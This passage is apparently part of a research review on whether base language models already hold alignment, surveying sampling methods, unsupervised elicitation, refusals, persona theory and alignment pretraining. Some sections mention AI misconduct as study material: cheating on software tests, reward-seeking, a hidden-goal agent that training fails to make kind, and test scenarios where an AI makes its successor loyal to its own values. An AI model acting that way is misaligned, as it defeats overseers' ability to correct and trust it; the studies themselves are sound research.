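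Lambert objects to the word "superficial". Small datasets improve chat scores, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Base models trained on maths problems by reinforcement learning, however, learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then improve on a range of reasoning tests. Lambert and Zhou and colleagues could both be right about where ability comes from and still disagree about how much work it takes to bring it out.

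Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that these critics take the hypothesis to mean that performance will level off after a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition does not imply this, because it includes a target score, and some targets may require an arbitrarily large amount of information. A short program can get a model most of the way to a target score even if the last few points require a very long program.

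The reply works, but it makes the claim so vague that it's hard to imagine results that would refute it. In the new version, a "relatively small" program reaches a "relatively high" score on many tasks, and both terms are deliberately left without numbers. The curves of program length against score are more informative than a verdict on whether alignment is superficial.

### Does reinforcement learning teach reasoning?

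The sharpest version of this dispute is about reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as maths and code.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training taught the model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model however many attempts both get.

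In maths tests of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the post-trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school maths problems that it solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them.

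They conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range.

The base models got no worked examples and often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses, but some of their many attempts were correct and properly formatted. This is more evidence that a base model's typical response is a poor guide to what it can do. However, an ability that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, so the improvement from post-training isn't minor, even if it is called "elicitation".

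If training only sharpens the base model's output distribution, a better sampling method should have the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing whole responses x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p is the base model's probability and α is greater than 1. This makes likely responses even more likely.

*Power sampling* can favor an opening that leads to one likely solution over an opening that leads to several less likely ones. Lowering the temperature doesn't have the same effect, because it sharpens only one token at a time. Suppose (with invented numbers) that opening A has a probability of 40% and leads to a single solution, while opening B has a probability of 60% and leads to three solutions with 20% each. With a temperature of 0.5, the weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so the model picks A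 31% of the time. With α = 2 applied to whole responses, A's weight is still 0.16 but B's is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the model picks A 57% of the time.

Nobody can list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate this. Their algorithm writes a draft, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version, depending largely on the probability the base model assigns to each, and repeats. They report that the algorithm nearly matched reinforcement learning on a set of competition-style maths problems, and beat it on coding and AlpacaEval, which the reinforcement learning didn't cover. However, two of their three models were Qwen2.5 models, which had already been trained on instruction data, and the third was instruction-tuned.

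*Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler with the same target that runs 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. Power sampling looks weaker on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5% on the competition-style problems, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On recent AIME problems it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The sampler may work poorly on long responses, so these results don't prove that the base model's most probable solutions are wrong.

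They also divided up the gain from reinforcement learning by inserting different tokens into the base model's responses:

| What they changed in the base model's responses | AIME 2022–2025 (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Made each response begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening, then the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7 |
| The trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed | 18.4 |
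| Used the trained model throughout | 19.3 |

One ordinary word supplied about a third of the gain, and that part is clearly elicitation, because the base model wrote everything after it. The rest depended mostly on the trained model's later choices, which fixed rules for adding words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce. It's unclear whether training taught the model something new at those points or made it pick an option to which the base model already gave meaningful probability. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds that power sampling also departs from the base model mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain, which suggests that the base model already gave meaningful probability to at least some of the trained model's choices.

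*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that reinforcement learning stops at the base model's limits, claiming that training with a curriculum can go beyond them. Scale also matters. DeepSeek spent only about 5% as much computing time on reinforcement learning for its R1 reasoning model as on pretraining its base model, and Lambert expects that share to keep growing. In the September 2026 edition of his book, he writes that the elicitation theory will probably hold only for lighter post-training. Yue and colleagues, Karan and Du, and Zhang and colleagues all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results can't rule that out.

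Even the "Alright" result doesn't clearly show what a model can learn from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that traces such openings to the model's training data, and Qwen3's pretraining included trillions of tokens written by other models.

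## Whether base models take in intentions and values that are not stated

Most of the tests so far measured something the user asked for, such as a correct sum or keywords in brackets. But people also want many things they don't mention. For example, someone who asks for a shorter version of a letter wants it to keep its meaning, and someone who asks for advice expects an honest answer. Yang counts these *implicit intentions* as part of alignment.

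He also makes the bold guess that a large enough model might learn them by resolving the conflicting intentions in its pretraining text by itself and settling on the spirit of the majority, which he takes to represent common human values.

That guess covers both knowing an implicit intention and acting on it. A model may do the first without the second, just as it may recognise an instruction without following it. *Alignment is proven tractable* gives an example in which a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to. A language model inferred what had really happened to the dog and suggested that the child ask their parents. The child hadn't asked for tact, so the model both knew an unstated wish and acted on it. But the model was presumably a chat assistant, and similar tests of base models are hard to find. The available evidence mostly concerns broad values such as truth,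 harm and fairness.

### Judging better than writing

If a base model can recognise a harmful response but still writes one, its own judgment might be enough to improve what it writes. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, tested this without training the model or giving it sample answers. Their method is a search:

1. The model proposes several short continuations of the response so far.
2. The software picks one and asks the same model whether the response is harmful or harmless. It asks twice, with the options in opposite orders, and averages the results. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1.
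3. The software passes this score back to the earlier pieces of text that led there, and partly to alternatives with similar meanings.
4. It rewinds and searches again. After enough searches, it commits to the continuation that it visited most and moves on to the next piece.

At each branch, the software follows the continuation with the highest value of

v + 2p√N / (1 + n)

where v is the average score so far, p is the model's probability for the continuation, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to all the alternatives together. The formula favors text that has scored well, but also gives likely text a chance if the search has neglected it.

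GPT-4 judged the results on a set of sensitive questions.

| Base model | Harmless, ordinary sampling (%) | Harmless, RAIN (%) | Harmless, best of 500 by the model's own choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 82.2 | 97.0 | 88.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 81.2 | 86.6 | 81.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 64.4 | 69.3 | 64.4 |

LLaMA-30B stayed about as helpful as before, so it didn't become safer just by saying less. The search took about four times as long as ordinary generation. Llama-2-13B also improved when ten people rated its responses, from 89.5% harmless to 96.6%.

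Li and colleagues separately measured how well the models judged whether a response was harmful. The 7-billion-parameter models were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while LLaMA-30B was right 81% of the time and Llama-2-70B 98%. The 81% alone is weak evidence of good judgment, because a judge that called everything harmless would be right about 82% of the time on LLaMA-30B's ordinary responses, though it's unclear what mix of responses the test used. But the search clearly helped, which it couldn't have done if the model had judged every response harmless.

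The larger base models therefore had some knowledge of harm that they didn't use when they simply continued the text. That modestly supports Yang's view that bigger models need less alignment training. However, the question given to the model named harm as the standard, so the model judged what counts as harmful but didn't choose to apply that standard. RAIN also improved truthfulness, but only in an experiment on Llama-2-13B-chat, which had already been post-trained.

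### Finding "true" and "helpful" without labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to extract a base model's idea of truth or helpfulness without giving it any correct answers. The model had to label claims as true or false. Depending on the task, the claim was that an answer about a common misconception was correct, that a solution to a school maths problem was correct, or that one response was "more helpful and harmless" than another.

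Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that make sense together. It gives each set of labels the score

U = α · Σ log p(labelᵢ | claimᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model could guess each label from the others. Two labels contradict each other if, for example, one ranks A above B and the other ranks B above A. Subtracting contradictions rules out trivial solutions, such as labeling every claim true. The constant α, usually 50, sets the balance between the two parts.

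The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises and sometimes even if U falls, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the base model on the final labels.

One illustration has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. A model could consistently judge honesty and correct code more harmless, or lying and cheating more harmless. It prefers the first set of judgments because of what it has learned about the word "harmless", which is nearly all the guidance it gets.

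| Task | Base model | Prompt only (%) | Trained on ICM's labels (%) | Trained on reference labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Llama-3.1-70B | about 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Maths solutions (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | about 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Helpful and harmless responses (Alpaca) | Llama-3.1-70B | about 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The reference labels for Alpaca came from one person per example, while the test answers were majority votes of four people, which probably made the human labels easier to beat. The prompt-only scores used Anthropic's long 2021 prompt of sample conversations, so even a carefully prompted base model seemed to have almost no knowledge of these standards.

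The TruthfulQA result is the most interesting for Yang's guess. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so a model that adopted the majority view would get many of its questions wrong. Llama-3.1-70B could evidently distinguish what is true from what people commonly write, at least for these questions. "The spirit of the majority data" would therefore be a poor description of what it learned about truth. The helpfulness test is different because it measures agreement with a majority.

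Wen and colleagues tested whether the labels worked only because the models tolerate errors. They made label sets that were equally accurate but had random mistakes, and these consistently worked worse. ICM's mistakes fit the model's understanding of the task, which makes the labels easier to learn from. It would also make the mistakes harder to notice if that understanding were slightly wrong.

ICM fails when the intention is specific to one person. In one test, the researchers pretended to like poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that would explain this. It treats the search as a preference for labels with a short description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. People have written a great deal about honesty but very little about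 any one stranger's taste in poems. ICM can therefore find values that many people share and discuss, but users still have to state the private wishes behind their requests.

The experiment on Claude 4 Sonnet came closest to building an assistant this way. Wen and colleagues used the base version to label 5,000 pairs of responses by the standard "more helpful, harmless, and honest", trained a reward model on the labels, and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average, by Anthropic's own reward model, as one whose reward model had learned from human labels. It did better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. With 5,000 pairs each, the human labels still produced a more accurate reward model on average.

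Contamination is a possible objection, since Llama-3.1's pretraining data isn't public. Wen and colleagues point out that the prompt-only scores were near chance and that the Claude training data can't have been in pretraining. The first point is weak because the experiment itself shows that a model can know something and still score near chance. The second rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have learned what "helpful and harmless" means partly from text about chatbots or written by them.

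### Moral self-correction came after feedback training

Yang gives *moral self-correction*, in which a model avoids harmful output when simply asked to, as an example of alignment that larger base models achieve by themselves. His source, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), didn't test any base models. Every model in its experiments had at least 50 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

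"The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models" tested models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters for stereotyping and discrimination. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab on an app, and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that there's no way to tell. Without further instructions, bias stayed near zero in the small models and rose sharply above 22 billion parameters. Asking the largest model to avoid stereotypes cut its bias score by about 43%, and asking it to reason first about how to do so cut the score by about 84%.

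The larger models therefore relied on stereotypes more by default, but were also better at avoiding them when asked. The request didn't define a stereotype, so the models must already have learned something about what one is. This is evidence that a model can learn what people want without acting on it.

How much of the ability depends on feedback training varies between the experiments:

- On the stereotype questions, more feedback training lowered bias, and did so most when the prompt also asked for an unbiased answer.
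- In a test of which pronouns the model used for different jobs, the amount of training made no clear difference. After only 50 steps, the largest model could avoid gendered pronouns or match real employment statistics, whichever the prompt requested.
- In a test about admitting law students to a class, the largest model at 50 steps was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. Asking it to ignore race made no difference. After 1,000 steps, the same request produced a preference of about 10 points for Black students.

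The pronoun result suggests that a large base model might take in some unstated intentions and values without feedback training. The admissions result suggests the opposite, because the model closest to a base model did not follow the request. Ganguli and colleagues credit the ability partly to better instruction following, which Yang thinks comes mainly from fine-tuning.

Some earlier evidence comes from models without feedback training. Ganguli and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-2 and T5 could identify stereotypes and toxicity in their own text, more accurately as they got larger. They also cite a study in which a much smaller model, RoBERTa-large, received ethical advice in plain language and stayed as biased as before. Here too, models seem to recognize bias before they can act on advice about it.

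Later papers disagree even about the general ability to self-correct morally. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that it needs 22 billion parameters. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues from models' behavior and internal activations that they are not sensitive to moral differences and use feedback poorly. Yang may be right about large base models, but the study he relies on can't show it.

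### Refusals before post-training

Refusals are a better test of whether a base model acts on an unstated value, because nothing in a harmful request tells the model to refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three base models on 100 harmful requests, using greedy decoding. Responses counted as refusals if they began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

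The prompts labeled the user and the assistant but contained no rules or sample answers. Qwen 1.5 0.5B responded adequately with its ordinary chat template. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers changed a label and added colons. They warn against relying heavily on the exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot.

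People who replied to the post suspected that the refusals came from the training data. Qwen's developers had added instruction data to pretraining by the next generation of the model, and Gemma's developers had filtered out unsafe text. Both models could also have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals on the web.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is the main evidence against this explanation. Its web data ends before ChatGPT's release, yet it refused about half the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while the chat version gave long moral explanations. The direction in the activations that controls refusals in the other two base models didn't work as well in LLaMA, and removing it didn't stop the refusals. Adding a refusal direction taken from the base model often made the model say that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help.

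One of the researchers later suggested a mundane explanation: "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" is very common on the internet. A model that picks up this reply has learned how people decline requests, but may have learned very little about harm. This can't be the full explanation if LLaMA declined harmful requests more often than harmless ones, as the averages suggest. Most likely, the models learned to decline some requests from old web text and learned to do it the way a chatbot does from newer data.

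Pythia 12B, another model whose training data predates ChatGPT, refused only 13% of the requests. With an opening line about a curious user and an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. The line doesn't mention harm. There is no figure for harmless requests, so Pythia may have started refusing everything. But a commenter on the post sensibly points out that a base model would probably expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples than an "assistant".

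### Many characters and no single speaker

On this view, a base model has no scruples of its own to measure. It continues the text of whichever character the prompt suggests. The pseudonymous writer Janus made this case in the September 2022 essay *Simulators*. *Janus' Simulators* explains that AI safety researchers had spent years debating designs such as the *oracle*, a system that answers questions. Janus argued that a model like GPT-3 is none of these but a *simulator*. It can produce an oracle, a liar or a chef without having that character's goals, much as the laws of physics govern both people and rocks without having people's goals.

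Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds made a similar argument in a 2023 paper on role play in language models. They imagine a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. If the player asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. The model never settled on an object, and by the same reasoning, it needn't have settled on one character with one set of intentions.

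A simplified version of the idea is

p(next text | prompt) = Σ p(character | prompt) · p(next text | character, prompt)

where the sum runs over everyone who might plausibly be writing. A prompt changes how likely each character is. It doesn't give an order to anybody.

This may explain why written rules had so little effect on base models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank chef and a flattering chef are equally likely to be answering readers. A line at the top promising complete honesty might appear above 20% of transcripts with frank chefs and 10% of those with flattering ones, since flatterers promise honesty too. That line would raise the probability of a frank chef from 50% to 67%. Suppose the prompt instead has a sample answer in which the chef tells a reader that her tiramisu failed because she rushed it. If 20% of frank chefs but only 1% of flatterers would write that,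 the probability rises from 50% to 95%. Llama-2-7B's safety score under URIAL fits this pattern, since adding a rule barely changed it until the prompt also showed a refusal.

*Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* recommends writing a prompt that leads the model to predict the wanted text next, whereas Yang suggests treating the base model like a person. The two approaches sometimes produce the same prompt, because a clear request to a competent person is often followed by a competent reply. They differ when people state what they want in a way that a real document wouldn't, or when a stern warning makes the forbidden behavior more likely because it reads like the opening of a story about somebody who ignores it.

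Anthropic's researchers now apply a version of this view to finished assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A user then talks to something like a character in a story, and the researchers recommend reasoning about that character in human terms. This supports Yang's advice once post-training has established the character. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account, adds that human-like behavior appears to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

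A commenter on *The persona selection model* prefers a different account, in which a base model has circuitry that simulates authors and further circuitry that decides which author to simulate. This difference matters because the commenter expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the existing character rather than switch to another. In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's researchers also say they are unsure how complete their own account is.

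A further difficulty is that the Assistant was originally a thinly defined character. In *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's early prompt had a base model continue conversations with a kind of AI that didn't exist yet. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of chefs and doctors, so a model can infer much of what they would do unasked. Apart from science fiction, it contained much less about helpful, honest and harmless AIs.

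### Knowing without caring

The gap between knowing and acting is also the subject of an older argument about powerful AI. Rob Bensinger gave it a well-known form in a 2013 LessWrong post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. It answers people who expect a very intelligent system to be safe because it will understand what its makers meant. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A sufficiently intelligent system will understand what people want.
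2. It will act on that understanding only if its goals give it a reason to.
3. Developers have to set its goals early, while it is still too limited to understand human values, because later it may be too powerful to correct.
4. So developers have to specify those values themselves, and nobody knows how to write them down.

If all this is right, the system's understanding comes too late to be useful. The argument applies even to a system that is neither stupid nor literal-minded and knows that its makers would be horrified.

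Matthew Barnett challenged the last two steps in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, so it had a useful understanding of human values while it was still far from being too powerful to correct. Developers might therefore be able to use the model's judgment as their specification instead of writing one. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about people, or that this solved the whole problem.

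Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, replied that they had never expected a capable AI to misunderstand human values. The hard part, they said, was always getting a system to aim for those values rather than just predict them. This reply defends the second step, which Barnett hadn't attacked, and leaves his point about timing mostly intact. A better objection, based on Goodhart's law, is that a powerful optimizer would seek out the strange cases that the judge gets wrong.

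GPT-4 had been through post-training, so it couldn't show whether the understanding came from pretraining. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that much of it does. In their Claude experiment, a base model's judgment also serves as the standard that another model learns to meet, which is roughly what Barnett has in mind. But they evaluated the resulting assistant with a reward model, which can show whether its responses look good but not why it produces them.

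It is almost trivially true that a base model by itself knows people's values without caring about them, since it will write a poisoner's lines as readily as a pharmacist's. The goals that later training produces matter more, and these could depend on whether the model already has a goal when that training begins. *Thoughts about how RLHF and related prosaic approaches could* considers a model that is already a very smart agent, with some unknown goal, when developers begin to train it on good answers. The model can work out which answers they want, so training strengthens its reasoning and its unknown goal but does little to make it kind. If developers instead start from a model without such a goal, and train it on replies that a very kind person might plausibly have written, they may strengthen a kindness that the model already knows how to portray.

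This is an argument for doing at least some alignment work on the base model, before long runs of reinforcement learning, using text that reads as if a person with the right values wrote it. The argument assumes that the base model has no hidden goal of its own and that the kind character survives later training.

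## Using natural language as training material

A prompt has no effect once someone removes it, so developers who want a character to last have to change the model's weights. They can still keep much of Yang's proposal by expressing the aim in text that the model reads or learns to predict during training. Yang accepts light tuning on diverse examples, so his advice allows this weaker form of the proposal. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, the language model gets only a number for each response, without the raters' reasons for it.

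The training text can be a prompt, a list of principles, a comment on a response, or a document about how an AI behaves. It isn't obvious that any of these should work, because written rules in a base model's prompt did little without examples. Training on the same rules could easily teach a model to repeat them without following them.

### Copying a prompt into the weights

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced context distillation, which preserves a prompt's effect after the prompt is removed, and applied it to Anthropic's long prompt of sample conversations.

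Developers could instead train the model on the prompt itself, but this teaches the model to predict the prompt rather than what would follow it. For example, a model prompted with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts that 64 comes next. Training on the same list makes the model very good at counting, but doesn't teach it to begin with 64.

Context distillation copies the effect of prompting by minimising

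L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model, and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. Suppose (with invented numbers) that after a request for tiramisu, the model begins an answer 60% of the time with the prompt and 10% of the time without it. The divergence is

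0.6 · log₂(0.6 / 0.1) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 1.08 bits

and training reduces it by moving the 10% toward 60%.

In practice, the researchers did this in three steps:

1. They collected passages, half from ordinary pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, with the answers labelled as the assistant's.
2. They put the prompt in front of each passage, ran their largest model on it, and stored the probabilities of the 50 likeliest tokens at each position.
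3. They removed the prompt and trained models to give the same probabilities for the passage alone.

The distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. Workers who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, so distillation seems to have made the model slightly worse in conversation.

Distillation makes the effect of a good prompt permanent and frees the context space the prompt occupied. But if the base model doesn't follow a rule in its prompt, the distilled model won't follow it either. Developers who want written aims to have more effect than they do in a prompt must increase that effect before distilling.

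### Principles that produce their own examples

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 with *Constitutional AI*, which uses short written principles to generate training data:

1. An assistant answers a request designed to draw out something harmful.
2. The assistant criticises its answer according to one of the principles, chosen at random, and then rewrites it. It can repeat this with other principles.
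3. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the answer in each pair that fits a principle better.
5. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning.

People still compared answers for helpfulness, but the principles replaced human judgments about harm. In the last step, though, the assistant learned from scores based on the principles. The assistant that wrote the first answers had already been trained to be helpful, so the method didn't test whether a base model can apply a principle.

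Sun and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2023 with Dromedary, which they built from the base model LLaMA-65B. They wrote 16 principles and five worked examples, in which the assistant notes the principles that apply to a query before answering it. With this text in its prompt, the base model answered a large set of queries, most of which it had generated itself. The researchers then removed the principles and examples from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on its own answers. The whole process required fewer than 300 lines of human-written text.

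Dromedary's training method is a form of context distillation that uses sampled answers instead of stored probabilities. Dromedary shows that a base model can generate most of its own training data, but the five examples make it hard to tell how much the principles contributed.

Both methods also fix the principles during training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Each training prompt comes with a set of principles chosen at random from a large pool, and the model writes a draft, checks it against those principles, and revises it. There are no correct answers to score against, so the method measures improvement relative to the model's own drafts and an unchanged copy of the model. The trained model reportedly handles new principles given in its prompt. If so, developers can state their aims in words after training, much as Yang wants, but only because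 training has taught the model how to apply principles stated this way.

### Feedback in words

A comment such as "too long, and it leaves out the ending" contains much more information than a score of 3 out of 5. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, tried to use this with a method called ALT:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt.
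2. A feedback provider attaches words to each response, such as "Excellent" or "Horrible".
3. Training makes each response more probable given its prompt and its feedback, by minimising −log p(response | prompt, feedback).
4. In the next round, the software puts the desired feedback in front of each prompt, and the process repeats.

Bad responses are useful here too, because the model learns what a "Horrible" summary looks like and nobody then asks for one.

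In the main experiments, a scoring model rated the responses, and software sorted them into five groups by score and gave each group a label in ordinary words. Each label conveys at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, no more than the group number would. This makes the comparison with Quark, an earlier method, unusually informative, because Quark also sorts responses into five groups but marks them with new tokens that mean nothing to the model at first. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the scores directly.

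| Measure | PPO | Quark, invented tokens | ALT, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, GPT-2 (lower is better) | 0.218 | 0.148 | 0.082 |
| Toxicity on unfamiliar story prompts | 0.234 | 0.193 | 0.113 |
| Summaries, win rate against PPO (%) | – | 36 | 50 |
| Prompts used to train the summariser | 116,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 |

ALT's advantage over Quark supports Yang's idea that a model learns better from ordinary language, because training can build on the meaning the words already had. The GPT-2 in the toxicity test was also an untuned base model. In a third experiment, on dialogue, phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful" made helpful responses more common, while numerical ratings of the same qualities did not.

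The comparisons with PPO are less reliable. Abadal Lloret and colleagues say that ALT reduced toxicity by 62% relative to PPO, but PPO's score came from an older version of the toxicity detector. Rescoring Quark with the newer version lowered its score from 0.196 to 0.148. ALT's toxicity is about 45% lower than Quark's new score. In summarisation, ALT matched PPO with about a sixth as many prompts, but it sampled 96 responses per prompt, so it may not have needed less computation.

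The researchers then had GPT-3.5-Turbo comment on the summaries in its own words, and the benefit disappeared. The resulting model won 33% of comparisons against PPO and 51% against its starting model. GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, and the researchers suspect that this made the comments hard to learn from. The variety of the comments may also have been a problem, because a detailed comment may occur only once in training, while the label "Good" occurs thousands of times.

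This result is disappointing for the proposal because detail is the main reason to prefer words to scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a poor critic by current standards, so a better one might well succeed. Constitutional AI avoids part of the difficulty by having the model turn each criticism into a better answer, so training doesn't require inferring what the criticism implies.

### Acting on what a model has only read

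All the methods so far train the model on responses, or at least on text labelled as the assistant's. Developers could go further and train it on documents that only describe how an assistant behaves. For this to work, the model has to learn a behavior from a description of it.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether base models can do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German and comes from a company called Latent AI. The training data contained no examples of these seven chatbots talking. The researchers then asked the models how Pangolin, or Latent AI's chatbot, would answer a question about the weather. The prompt didn't mention German, and the models couldn't write out any reasoning first. The researchers call this ability *out-of-context reasoning*, because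 the model has to use facts from training that are missing from its prompt.

The models failed when trained on one description of each chatbot. When the researchers added 300 paraphrases of each description, the models succeeded on questions about Pangolin and partly succeeded on questions about Latent AI's chatbot, which require two facts. Larger models did better. The varied wording helped, rather than the extra repetition. With the size of the dataset held fixed, accuracy was about 0% when the same wording was repeated, but it exceeded an untrained model's 2% once a tenth of the data was paraphrases.

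A single copy of a company's principles in the pretraining data would probably have little effect on a model's behavior. The model needs to read the same content in many forms.

The model also has to work out that the content applies to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to an actor with amnesia who reads a newspaper story about himself, which says that the actor must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he realises that he is that actor. Their test avoided this difficulty by naming the chatbot or its maker in the prompt.

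Another limitation is that models use facts less flexibly after training on them than when the facts are in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same made-up information both ways. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Each tested name came before its description in the dataset, and the model had to choose the right name when given the description. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had come after descriptions in the training data.

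The gap was smaller in other tests. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge, in which other statements could support the same conclusion. That is encouraging for developers who want to teach a coherent character through text. (The model that read the facts in its prompt was instruction-tuned, so these results may not carry over to base models.)

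Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. They had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset worked about as well as putting the original documents in the prompt, and sometimes better. As with context distillation, the model first uses the text in its prompt, where it reasons well, and is then trained on the result.

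Training has a clear advantage over prompting because its effects are harder to argue away. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared a model trained to believe whatever facts its prompt listed with models that were each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact. The first model believed its prompt more than an ordinary model would, but it gave way more easily than the document-trained models when a user pushed back over several turns.

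### Documents about how AIs behave

Researchers call training on such texts *synthetic document fine-tuning*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a typical version:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the desired belief is true.
2. Have a language model extract the individual facts.
3. Have it expand those facts into thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
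4. Train the target model to predict these documents, just as in pretraining.

Each description in that study yielded about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens. The documents described what certain authorities reward but never showed an AI responding to those rewards, because the model might simply have imitated that AI. Developers who want to instil good behavior have no reason to avoid imitation. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), several groups have now mixed documents meant to teach values into pretraining or midtraining.

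Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same text after a filter removed most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

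The researchers then gave the base models thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations from the articles but not those from the textbooks.

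| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios (%) | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect. Each article scenario had an average of about 2,800 documents written around it, so the 9% could partly reflect training for the test. The 6% on textbook scenarios makes that less of a worry, though those questions had the same author and two-option format as the article questions.

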